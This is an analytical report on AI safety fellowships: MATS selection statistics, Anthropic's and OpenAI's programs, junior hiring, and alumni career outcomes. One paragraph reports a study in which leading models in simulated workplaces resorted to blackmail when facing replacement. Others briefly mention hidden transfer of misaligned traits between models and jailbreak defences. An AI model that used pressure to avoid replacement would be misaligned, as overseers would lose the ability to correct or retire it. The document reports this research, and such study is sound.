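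In this example the program gives coding slightly too much weight, but dropping coding would be a much bigger mistake. Among applicants, the sum of the coding and judgment scores has a correlation of 0.99 with performance, while judgment alone has a correlation of 0.80. Real selection is far less accurate, but the near-zero correlations at MATS could still come from either a useless test or a useful one that reviewers weighted slightly too heavily. They suggest that giving the test more weight would not have helped.

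MATS could learn more about how well coding scores predict performance by admitting a few people regardless of their scores and comparing their ratings with everyone else's. These people would take places from applicants whom mentors preferred, which is a significant drawback in a program with room for about 120.

### How much an application can predict

*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* examines how well mentors' ratings can be predicted from applicants' coding test results, education and counts of the skills in which they were familiar, practised or expert. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, it also includes reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. It reports R², the share of the variance in mentors' ratings that these features together account for.

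A model with many features and few people will fit partly by luck. Five meaningless features would be expected to explain 9% of the variance among 57 fellows. The usual correction is:

Adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) ÷ (n − k − 1)

where n is the number of fellows and k the number of features. Counting the three levels of skill separately, there are five features in 7.0 and nine in the later cohorts:

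| Cohort | Fellows | Variance explained | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 8% | 0% |
| 8.0 | 67 | 34% | 23% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 26% | 12% |

The author concludes that applications explain less than 25% of the variance in fellows' ratings. This fits the adjusted figures but contradicts the unadjusted ones for two of the three cohorts. Most of what determines a fellow's rating is missing from the application, or at least from the parts MATS turned into numbers. Some of it can't be known when the fellow applies, such as whether the project will be feasible or whether the fellow will get on with the mentor.

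The reviewers' four scores seem to have contributed much of the predictive power. *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* found that these scores alone explained 16% of the variance in 8.0 and 18% in 9.0. When MATS had a language model sort the same applicants' skills into the three levels, the counts explained only 5% and 6%, not much more than chance would produce. The comparison is unfair to the 2026 system because it leaves out the detailed scores for research, engineering and other skills that the system also derives from such evidence. There were no ratings for 10.0 at the time of the analysis, so nobody could yet tell whether those detailed scores predicted performance as well as human reviewers' scores had.

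Publication record was the most consistent signal, helping to predict both mentors' ratings and whether fellows published after the program (*Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*). This is partly because people who have published before tend to publish again. MATS can learn little from a publication record when an applicant has not yet had a chance to do research.

### How far to trust the ratings

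All these results rely on mentors' ratings to measure fellows' performance. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the program's mission. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the four scores that captures the most variation between fellows. If the four scores were unrelated, this combination would capture about 25% of the variation. In cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, it captured 60% to 69%, with nearly equal weight on each score.

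The author attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's overall impression of someone colours every score. This is probably part of the explanation, but people who are good at one part of research are often good at the others. The scores are also less alike than "one thing" implies. The combination captured 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.47 to 0.59 if every pair of scores has the same correlation r (the share captured is then (1 + 3r) ÷ 4). A second dimension accounted for another 21% to 23%.

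In winter 2023–24, according to MATS, mentors at frontier labs rated their fellows' commitment to reducing AI risk at an average of 7.3 out of 10, while other mentors gave an average of 8.0. MATS suggested that the lab mentors were stricter, that their fellows were less committed, or probably both. A critic thought it much more likely that the fellows were less committed. The averages can't settle the question because the two groups of mentors rated different fellows.

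Noise in the ratings makes every predictor look weaker. The reliability of a rating is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between fellows, and it limits the correlation anyone can observe:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

If the ratings had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.28, and even a perfect application process could explain only half of the variance in ratings. The analysis includes no estimate of reliability, but MATS could make one by checking how closely raters agreed on the fellows who had more than one rating. After interviewing employers in 2025, MATS recommended standardised mentor evaluations.

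Reviewers' grades for fellows' research plans correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0) and had almost no relation to whether fellows later published (*Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*). Some disagreement makes sense, because research can fail even when the plan is well argued. But because the grades and ratings agree so little, a selection process that predicted one well might barely predict the other.

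The ratings are also a poor guide to whether selection has improved. In a forum comment, *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, someone speaking for MATS wrote that measures of fellows' technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently increased. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* shows at most a slight rise, with average ratings of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 in cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, and only the first three of these cohorts had finished when the comment appeared. Fellows may still have improved, because mentors may expect more as the field advances, and a new mentor has no earlier cohort to compare with.

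### Admissions after the analysis

MATS has kept a coding test, among other assessments. For the winter 2027 cohort, it gave all applicants a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Empirical-track applicants who passed the first stage were then assessed on research taste, programming or both before choosing streams. The programming assessment takes three to five hours, so it can resemble research engineering more closely than a short test does, but it also takes up more of applicants' time. MATS then matched fellows to streams using both sides' rankings.

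The 10.0 fellows finished their main program in the summer. If their mentors rated them as mentors did in earlier cohorts, MATS can now check whether the composite predicted anything that the mentors' own choices did not.

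## AI companies' own fellowships and the use of fellowships in hiring

Researchers at AI companies were already mentoring MATS fellows when their employers started their own fellowships. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced one in 2024, and OpenAI followed in 2026. Each company chooses its fellows, provides the mentors and pays for the research. More than a third of Anthropic's past fellows have joined its staff.

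### Anthropic's program

Anthropic's pilot fellowship had room for 10 to 15 people, who would work full time with its mentors for six months from March 2025 but would not be its employees. Anthropic said that many talented engineers and researchers were interested in AI safety but unsure how to move into it. Its researchers had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year and had published many of them at leading venues. Anthropic aimed the pilot mainly at mid-career technical professionals and wanted every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper.

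Anthropic then tried other lengths. For a later cohort, Anthropic advertised about two months with a possible extension of four more. By early 2026 it had settled on four months, again with a possible extension. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week (£2,310 in Britain), about $15,000 a month for computing, and a shared workspace in Berkeley or London. A place of about 17 weeks therefore costs roughly $125,000, not counting benefits or the mentor's time:

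17 × $3,850 + 4 × $15,000 = $125,450

MATS will pay its January 2027 fellows less than half as much a week as Anthropic pays, though it also provides housing. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, so they must already be able to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. MATS does sponsor visas, according to Larkin. Larkin also cites an estimate that Anthropic accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants. That would be just over 30 people, but Larkin does not specify whether the applicant count includes unfinished applications.

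Fellows work on experiments that fit Anthropic's research priorities, mostly using public models and tools. In one project, fellows used a "teacher" model with a preference for owls to generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on them. The student developed the same preference. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only if both models had the same base model. A developer that trains one model on another's output could therefore pass on a fault that can't be seen in the data.

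Other projects were closer to Anthropic's immediate needs. One fellow developed a method that uses only a handful of examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and Anthropic made it a key part of the protections on some of its deployed models. Other fellows built agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in smart contracts, the programs that control money on a blockchain.

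### What the success rates can show

In autumn 2026, Anthropic reported that more than 200 fellows had taken part in its fellowship since early 2025. Over 65% had published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined Anthropic full time to work on AI safety. At the start of the year, Anthropic had reported higher figures, writing that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer.

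The two sets of figures describe different groups, so they don't show that the program became less successful as it grew. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* attributes the 80% to the first cohort, while the program notice on the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page attributes it to "one of our earlier cohorts". If that cohort had the planned 10 to 15 fellows, one fellow's outcome would change the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points.

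The later publication figure appears to cover everyone who has taken part, including people who may have had little time to publish. For example, if 130 of 200 fellows (65%) had published and 40 had started too recently to publish anything, the rate among the other 160 would be 81%, about the same as the earlier figure.

Anthropic also changed what it counted. Some papers that fellows produce are never published, and some people turn down offers. If 40% of fellows received offers and seven in eight accepted, 35% would join, so both hiring figures could describe equally successful cohorts. The rates may still have fallen, but to show that, Anthropic would have to report how many people started in each cohort and how many had published or joined within, say, a year. The number of people hired has almost certainly risen, since 40% of 15 fellows is six people and 35% of even 100 fellows is 35.

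### Tracks outside safety

By September 2026 the program had five tracks, according to the University of Southern California's engineering school (USC Viterbi, 2026). They were AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and the Anthropic Institute, which covers economics and policy.

Fellows in the systems track might speed up the preparation of training data or debug the training process, according to ICT Frame's *Anthropic Launches 2026 Fellows Program*. Those in reinforcement learning build training environments meant to improve both the safety and the capabilities of Anthropic's main models. Some fellows therefore do some capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Safety and capabilities can be hard to separate, since a model that learns to stop cheating on programming tasks also becomes a better programmer.

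Anthropic also recruited philosophers, lawyers, economists, cognitive scientists and policy scholars for a separate fellowship from January to May 2027. The job advertisement, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, offers $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, at least one and a half times what an ordinary fellow earns. A philosopher might write difficult ethical cases to test Claude's judgment, and a legal scholar might build a dataset on laws relevant to AI. PIBBSS also recruits philosophers and lawyers, but mainly hopes they will bring new ideas to AI safety, whereas Anthropic wants them to evaluate and improve Claude's reasoning in their fields. Better reasoning may make Claude safer, but it also makes Claude a better product.

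### The Anthropic Residency

In autumn 2026 Anthropic opened a residency for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI research. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months, and residents don't need a background in machine learning. They earn the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or £265,000 to £375,000 in Britain according to Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026). An earlier Anthropic residency also sought experts from other technical fields and asked them to be open to a full-time job if the placement went well.

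Anthropic said it created the new residency because AI research increasingly depends on framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing, which senior people in other quantitative fields can often do already. Yet residents will work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined. That makes sense while they are still learning the field, but it gives them little chance to use the skills Anthropic is recruiting them for. The MATS Residency pays much less but lets residents pursue their own agendas.

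| | Length | Pay | Intended for | Tools and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | Technical people at any career stage | Mostly public models and tools |
| Anthropic Conceptual Reasoning | 4 months | $100,000 to $167,000 in total | Researchers in philosophy, law, economics and similar fields | Claude and internal evaluation tools |
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | $350,000 to $500,000 a year | Established technical leaders | Frontier models and a computing budget |
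| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend | Researchers and practitioners from various fields | API credits, no internal systems |

### OpenAI's Safety Fellowship

OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship on April 6, 2026, as a pilot to run from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027. Fellows have OpenAI mentors and are expected to produce substantial research, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Priority subjects include safety evaluations, ethics, robustness, privacy, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. Fellows can work remotely or from the shared Berkeley office of Constellation, which also runs Astra. Constellation also handles applications and interviews for Anthropic's fellowship, so it has a part in several of the main routes into the field.

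OpenAI announced its safety fellowship hours after The New Yorker published an investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, and Farrow pointed out the timing. They reported that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) adds that OpenAI had promised the superalignment team 20% of its computing power over four years, but dissolved it within a year, after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, is now a potential mentor for Anthropic's fellows. OpenAI disbanded a later team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026.

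The timing alone is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives. OpenAI could have chosen the announcement date in response to the article, but arranging mentors, an office and an application process would have taken more than a few hours. A better criticism, from The Next Web, is that the fellowship has people work on safety from outside the company instead of rebuilding its internal teams. The fellowship may produce useful research, but fellows with API credits can test only models that OpenAI already offers to customers, while an internal team can examine a model before release and argue for a delay.

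OpenAI also has a general residency that can lead to a research post. Hart Andrin spent several years as a researcher at hedge funds before going through the residency and becoming a research scientist at the company, according to OpenAI's introduction at an event for its online forum.

### Why employers hire people they have watched

A fellowship lets an employer see someone work before offering them a job. The 23 interviews that MATS Research conducted in late 2025 help explain why AI safety employers value this so much. Few senior people are free to supervise newcomers, so a bad hire wastes time that is in short supply. If a senior researcher can supervise three juniors, one bad hire takes up a third of that capacity, and the employer can't easily add more.

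Degrees, interviews and papers are poor evidence that someone can work with little guidance. A paper doesn't show which author had the idea or how often a supervisor had to step in. The interviewees gave more weight to their own experience of working with the candidate, or to a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgment they trusted. MATS Research calls such a recommendation "calibrated". An employer can learn far more from a mentor who has supervised 20 fellows and ranks this one among the best three than from a professor who describes every student as brilliant.

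Hiring in this way favours people who already know a trusted researcher, which was one of the barriers that MATS's founders wanted to remove. Fellowships partly remove it, because people without such connections can leave with a respected reference if they are admitted. Applicants who are rejected still face the same barrier, so fellowship admissions affect who can enter the field at all.

MATS Research suggested giving each fellow a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering qualities such as research taste, speed and independence. This would help fellows whose mentors are not well connected. However, mentors might rate more generously if they knew employers would read the ratings, and some mentors already score more strictly than others. Employers would therefore also need to know how a mentor had rated other fellows.

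Supervision was not the only obstacle. Some larger organisations had staff with time to supervise but could not get permission to add posts.

### Longer observation or shorter trials

Employers also disagreed about how long they needed to observe candidates. Some wanted more than three months, which they thought was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. A good mentor corrects mistakes every week, so both kinds of fellow may finish with a good paper.

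Others asked for four-week work trials, which would give up most of the research to assess four to five times as many candidates. The main MATS program is three times as long, so the shorter length alone would allow only about three times as many. Reaching four to five times as many would require either larger intakes or a comparison with a longer program.

In four weeks, an employer can probably tell whether someone writes sound code and works well with the team. It takes longer to see whether they can choose a good problem or abandon a bad one. Kane's team at MATS, for example, spent five weeks just looking for a project. An employer could start with a short trial and extend it for the most promising people, much as Anthropic did when it offered two months with a possible four-month extension.

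Short trials would be harder on candidates. If an employer assessed five times as many people for the same number of jobs, the average candidate's chance of being hired would be a fifth as high. Someone with a job might have to leave it for the trial, and rejected candidates would have no finished research to show the next employer.

### Jobs that fellowships rarely lead to

Frontier AI companies distinguish between people who research new safety methods and people who build those methods into products. The second group has to make models less harmful without making them worse at following instructions, programming or getting facts right. People outside the companies can't easily practise this work because they don't have the companies' systems. It also requires senior engineering skills, so companies often give these jobs to engineers they already employ.

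Anthropic's fellows mostly use external tools, and OpenAI's have no access to internal systems, so even these companies' own fellowships don't give much practice with the code behind a commercial model. MATS Research proposed that fellows work on a large shared codebase, where they would have to understand other people's code and coordinate their changes. That would teach some of the same skills without giving outsiders access to a company's secrets.

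Policy employers described a similar gap, saying that many technically strong candidates did not know how government agencies work or how Congress makes laws. The interviewees thought candidates would learn more from a placement in a congressional office or agency than from an independent policy project. MATS Research conducted fewer interviews about governance, so this finding is less certain.

### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

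MATS Research uses three names for the kinds of people employers want:

| Type | What they do |
|---|---|
| Iterator | Quickly runs experiments and develops ideas within an established research agenda |
| Connector | Creates a new research agenda or approach |
| Amplifier | Helps other people's research succeed, manages projects across organisations, or turns technical findings into policy |

Technical employers mainly wanted Iterators at the time of the interviews. Most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the daily experimental work. Demand for Amplifiers was also growing, especially in governance.

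A reader asked how accurate MATS's predictions in a similar 2024 report had been, and worried about what would happen if the expected jobs for Connectors and Amplifiers never appeared. The author, John Teichman, replied that MATS had not formally checked. Teichman's impression was that the three types still made sense, but companies now wanted Iterators with "extreme research taste", or people who combined the first two types.

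Teichman acknowledged that most organisations begin with one Connector who has a new agenda, and everyone else works on it. Even if Connectors become more valuable, an organisation may need only one or two. A fellow trained to set an agenda might therefore have to start an organisation or find a grant, as many early MATS fellows did. AI could change this if one person with a good idea can direct many automated researchers, but that person would also need fewer colleagues.

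### How AI is changing junior hiring

The interviewees expected that within two to five years employers would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work. They had found that senior engineers got much more from AI programming tools because they could recognise badly designed code and tell the system how to fix it. Junior engineers often accepted the code as it was, and somebody had to rewrite it later.

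The shift away from junior hires came sooner at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company was filling a smaller share of technical posts with juniors, and that its hiring managers increasingly valued autonomy and judgment over technical expertise and implementation. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) gives the study's figures. The junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in 2025 to 9% in mid-2026, and the junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In an April 2026 company survey, roughly one in three machine learning managers and one in five software engineering managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people.

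The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell to a third of what it had been, but the company was still hiring more technical staff overall. The number of juniors hired would have stayed the same only if technical hiring had tripled. Anthropic's total staff did triple in a year, so the number of juniors hired may have fallen less than their share did.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the study's framing and Anthropic's motives. Anthropic had an interest in attributing the change to AI, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and sells the AI agents whose effects the study measured. A fast-growing, well-known company might also hire fewer juniors because more experienced people apply. But the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026) that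 junior staff numbers grew more slowly in jobs where people used Claude for more complex work. This supports the company's explanation, though those jobs may differ in other ways.

Other employers may not follow Anthropic, which has adopted AI unusually fast. If they do, fellowships will become more important to newcomers, who will need somewhere to develop research judgment before anyone hires them. Fellows will also gain less from spending three months learning to run experiments that an AI agent can run. Kane's experience at MATS, where Claude Code wrote the code but could spoil a blind comparison, suggests that fellows would do better to spend the time learning to tell whether an experiment answers the question.

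Anthropic's fellowship passed 200 participants during roughly the same period that the junior share fell. Some fellows probably do work that a junior employee might otherwise have done, without any guarantee of a job afterward. But the timing doesn't show that fellows replaced employees, and Anthropic might not have hired regular employees to do the same research.

### Who chooses the questions and who gets the people

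AI safety research depends on a few philanthropists for money, and company fellowships such as Anthropic's pay for places beyond those that donors can support. Fellows also learn from people who work on the most capable models and know which safety problems come up in practice. The method for blocking jailbreaks went into use partly because the person who developed it was working with the company that needed it.

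Other researchers can also use much of the work. Fellows contributed to Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released publicly, and to public tools for tracing a model's internal steps. The companies also fund some research that is unflattering to the industry. In one project, fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated workplaces and found that models from several companies resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals.

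The first objection to company fellowships is that the company's staff largely set the research agenda. Anthropic's mentors pitch the projects, and although fellows choose among them and help shape them, they cannot choose a question that no mentor wants to supervise. A company has little reason to pay someone to investigate whether it should stop training larger models or whether its own safety commitments are too weak, so such projects can be rare even if nobody forbids them.

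Fellows who want a job at the company have a further reason to please it. In its 2026 advertisement, Anthropic listed interest in a full-time role there among the signs that an applicant might be a good fit. A fellow hoping for an offer may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the people who will decide whether to make one. The terms of the program don't show that this has happened, but they make it more likely than in a program whose organisers have no jobs to offer.

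The companies also hire people whom other employers want. Nonprofits and government bodies need technical staff who can check the companies' claims, but they often can't match the companies' salaries. Anthropic, which employs over a third of its former fellows, has months to get to know them before anyone else can make an offer. But most fellows don't join Anthropic, and the company says it has helped many to work on safety elsewhere, though it gives no number. Some of those it hired might have joined an AI company anyway, so the loss to other employers is smaller than the number hired, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

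AI companies also influence independent programs. Many MATS mentors work at these companies, and some MATS fellows hope to join them. Unlike company programs, however, MATS can also choose mentors from universities, nonprofits and government, and can give more places to subjects that companies neglect. Funding those places matters more as company programs grow, particularly for research that doesn't need access to a company's models and might lead to conclusions the company would not like.

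## What fellows did afterwards

Anthropic knows how many of its fellows it has hired, but an independent program has to ask its alumni where they work or look them up. MATS has published the most on this, beginning with a survey in 2024.

### The 2024 alumni survey

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people responded, 46% of the alumni. Of those, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Others had returned to a PhD, and one was a postdoc in an unrelated subject who still thought about alignment in their spare time.

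The 29% figure is hard to interpret because an independent researcher may have a good grant or may be looking for a job. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. Over half of the respondents (54%) had got past the first round for at least one job, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer, which is at most 25 people, or about a third of those who answered.

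The results also depend on the 54% of alumni who did not respond. If none of them were in the field, the share of all alumni working on alignment, in a job or independently, would be:

0.46 × 78% + 0.54 × 0% = 36%

If all of them were, it would be:

0.46 × 78% + 0.54 × 100% = 90%

Neither extreme is likely. Alumni who had left the field had less reason to answer, so the true share was probably below 78%. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be in the field, the true share would be 57%. If only people with jobs or internships are counted, the range is 23% to 77%.

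Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since the program, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the field's discussion. MATS also reports that for 78% of respondents, the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This must be a share of those who answered that question, since only 68% had published anything. The figure also groups "probably" with "possibly", which is a much weaker claim. MATS sped up publication by more than six months for 10% and by one to six months for 14%.

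MATS first reported that 7% of respondents worked on AI capabilities, then corrected this to 1.4%, or one person. MATS explained in an erratum that the original figure counted five people. Two were outside the survey's scope because they had not finished the program by summer 2023, and another two did not answer until September 2024, after MATS had compiled its statistics. Including those two late answers would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS thought this would be misleading because it had left out other late answers.

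Two of the three remaining alumni worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, though one also worked on alignment. The third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which many people would not call capabilities work. Alumni on safety teams at AI companies generally put themselves in the alignment category.

### MATS's later figures

In its call for the winter 2026 cohort, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field that were still active. It gave about the same percentages for all its alumni when it advertised the summer 2026 cohort, and again for pre-2025 alumni in its call for autumn 2026. The repeated figures probably come from the same count, so they are not independent evidence.

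MATS had told a reader of the 2024 survey that it was researching where every former fellow worked, since this information is usually public. If the 80% figure comes from that research, non-response is much less of a problem. For the first four cohorts to reach 80%, about 82% of those who did not answer in 2024 would have to be in the field, assuming the respondents' situations hadn't changed. That is possible, especially since some alumni who were studying in 2024 will have found jobs. But the figure appears in advertisements that don't define safety or security work, and Kidd has written that an independent analysis would be better than an internal one.

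The founders include Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, an interpretability organisation. One respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that Apollo would not exist without MATS, but the respondent from Timaeus thought something like its research agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, more than a year later. Kidd wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that most of the founders were probably interested in starting something before they arrived.

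MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses 106 of them, and the numbers in its table imply that about 95% worked at AI safety organisations and about 81% at frontier labs. The second figure can't be right, because Kidd estimates that only 22% of alumni worked on safety at any for-profit company and about 2% worked on capabilities at frontier labs. The analysis's summary gives the share at AI safety organisations as "50–80%+", which doesn't match the table either. Of the 106 people, 33 were from the summer 2025 cohort, which was still running or had only just finished. The survey therefore adds little to what was known about careers.

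Publications are easier to check. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts fellows with at least one tracked publication after the program. The analysis lists fellows who stayed for an extension separately:

| Cohort | Main program only | Stayed for the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
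| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| Winter 2026 | 12 of 87 (14%) | Not yet separate |

The figure for winter 2026 is low mainly because that cohort had finished only about six weeks before the analysis. In each of the four earlier cohorts, fellows who stayed longer were more likely to publish. The extra months may have helped, but MATS also chose people for the extension partly because their research was going well.

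### Alumni of nine fellowships

Christopher Clay looked beyond MATS in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 647 people from nine programs. Clay used LinkedIn profiles that mentioned one of the programs. Some belonged to people who were still in a fellowship, and Clay estimates that the profiles represent roughly a third to a half of all alumni. After extracting information from the profiles with AI tools, Clay judged that about 80% of the people worked in AI safety.

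Clay produced that figure quickly, without a formal definition of AI safety work, and calls it a rough indication. When two readers were surprised that it was so high, Clay pointed out that MATS had reported a similar share. That support is only partly independent, because MATS alumni make up a third of the sample. People who work in AI safety also have more reason to list a safety fellowship on their profile than people who have left. If the sample covers half of all alumni, the share of all alumni in the field could be from 40% to 90%. If it covers a third, the range is 27% to 93%.

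The dataset is more useful for tracing who did several fellowships, since that takes less judgment. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship:

| Program | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
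| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA fellows were about three times as likely as MATS fellows to do another fellowship afterward. The gap is 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 23), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Clay concludes that ERA may serve as an earlier step than its reputation suggests, which would fit the many junior fellows it took in its first years.

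The difference may also come from how the programs are organised. Most MATS fellows stay for an extension, which doesn't count as a second fellowship. An ERA fellow who wants six more months with a mentor usually has to apply to another program. Some people in the MATS sample had also taken part too recently to have done anything else.

Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of alumni went on to another fellowship, since all nine programs were meant to lead directly to a job. A second fellowship also takes a place that could have gone to a newcomer. A reader replied that a fellowship combines mentoring with money for changing careers, and that some people need six months instead of three. Others might make the change later or never.

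The reader's explanation seems more plausible in most cases. A second placement may also satisfy employers who want to see more than three months of someone's work. Catherine Brewer, for example, did the CERI fellowship, then one at GovAI, and then joined Open Philanthropy. Brewer found the second more helpful. The two most closely linked pairs of programs in Clay's data are ERA and GovAI, with 13 people moving between them, and MATS and SPAR.

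Doing a second fellowship would be wasteful if people did it only because there were no jobs, and learned little from it. Testing this would require comparing how soon people got jobs after one fellowship and after two, and asking those who did two what they had applied for in between. Clay's data don't cover this, and they probably undercount repeat fellowships because people are less likely to list a less competitive program on LinkedIn.

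### What people in the field say influenced them

Alumni data show what people did after a fellowship. Coefficient Giving has instead asked people in or near the field how they got there. Asya Bergal, who works on the funder's grants for bringing people into the field, describes the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026).

In 2023 Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. About 60% named a program or organisation that the funder supported. University groups were named most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%). Only six people, or 2%, named MATS.

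That result is weak evidence of how much MATS affects its participants. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and only 36 people had been through MATS before winter 2022–23, when another 58 started. Most respondents had never attended MATS, so they could not have named it. The six who did name it equal about 6% of the combined 94 fellows, and the survey will have missed many of the others. University groups had existed for longer and reached far more people, so the percentages can't show which kind of program does more for each participant.

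The survey suggests that many people became interested in catastrophic risks well before they reached a fellowship, through a student group, a book or a website. Hobbhahn had prepared for AI safety work since first reading about it in 2015, and joined MATS in early 2023. A fellowship can still be decisive for someone who is already interested. Hobbhahn told Bergal that MATS had provided the first members of Apollo's team and the time to develop a research agenda.

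Bergal acknowledges several weaknesses in the survey. The funder found respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations it was evaluating, and people may have thought of programs it supported because they knew who was asking. The survey also reached few people who had tried a program and then left the field. It is therefore better evidence that programs like these have influenced some careers than of how often they do. Bergal also warns against using influences from before 2023 to choose between programs today.

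### The objection that fellowships feed capabilities work

A program that teaches machine learning research may supply companies with people who make AI more powerful. In May 2023, MATS replied to this and other criticisms that AI safety was recruiting too quickly. It argued that most of its fellows would have worked in AI anyway, since the typical fellow was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. It advertised mostly in AI safety circles, chose people motivated by reducing catastrophic risk, and paid less than an industry internship.

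MATS also thought that one typical fellow working on safety was worth 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers. It argued that more useful work remained in safety, and that most capabilities researchers worked on things that mattered little, such as image generation. At that rate, five fellows who went into capabilities would cancel out the work of at most one who went into safety.

The first part of this reply weakens the case for MATS as well as the case against it. If fellows already cared about AI risk and would have worked in AI anyway, the program probably did not create many capabilities researchers. But it may not have created many safety researchers either, because some fellows would have gone into safety without it. Selecting more carefully for commitment makes the program safer, but may also reduce its effect on what fellows do.

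A commenter on Bergal's post defended programs like MATS with some invented numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS sends 500 people into each group. The ratio improves from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1:

10,500 ÷ 1,500 = 7

The commenter considered even this split very pessimistic, given the results of the 2024 survey. But an improved ratio doesn't show that the program does good. With these starting numbers, the ratio improves whenever fewer than ten people go into capabilities for each one who goes into safety. Even a program that sent 900 people into capabilities and 100 into safety would improve the ratio, to 9.9 to 1.

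The net effect depends on how much each person's work matters:

Net effect = safety researchers added × benefit of each − capabilities researchers added × harm of each

With 500 people in each group, the program does good only if a safety researcher reduces risk more than a capabilities researcher increases it. Some alumni would have been in the same kind of job without the program, so the number of alumni in each kind of job differs from the number the program added.

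Kidd replied that one new safety researcher might offset about 100 capabilities researchers, though 10 was also a reasonable estimate. Kidd added that MATS's career data showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. That is a much less favourable ratio than earlier figures imply:

| Source | In safety | In capabilities or similar work | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024, including independent researchers | 78% | 1.4% | 56 to 1 |
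| MATS survey, 2024, jobs and internships only | 49% | 1.4% | 35 to 1 |
| Kidd, 2025 | 80% | About 2%, at frontier labs only | 40 to 1 |
| Clay, nine fellowships | About 80% | 4.5%, in jobs outside safety teams at frontier labs | 18 to 1 |
| Kidd, 2026 | Not given | Not given | 8 to 1 |

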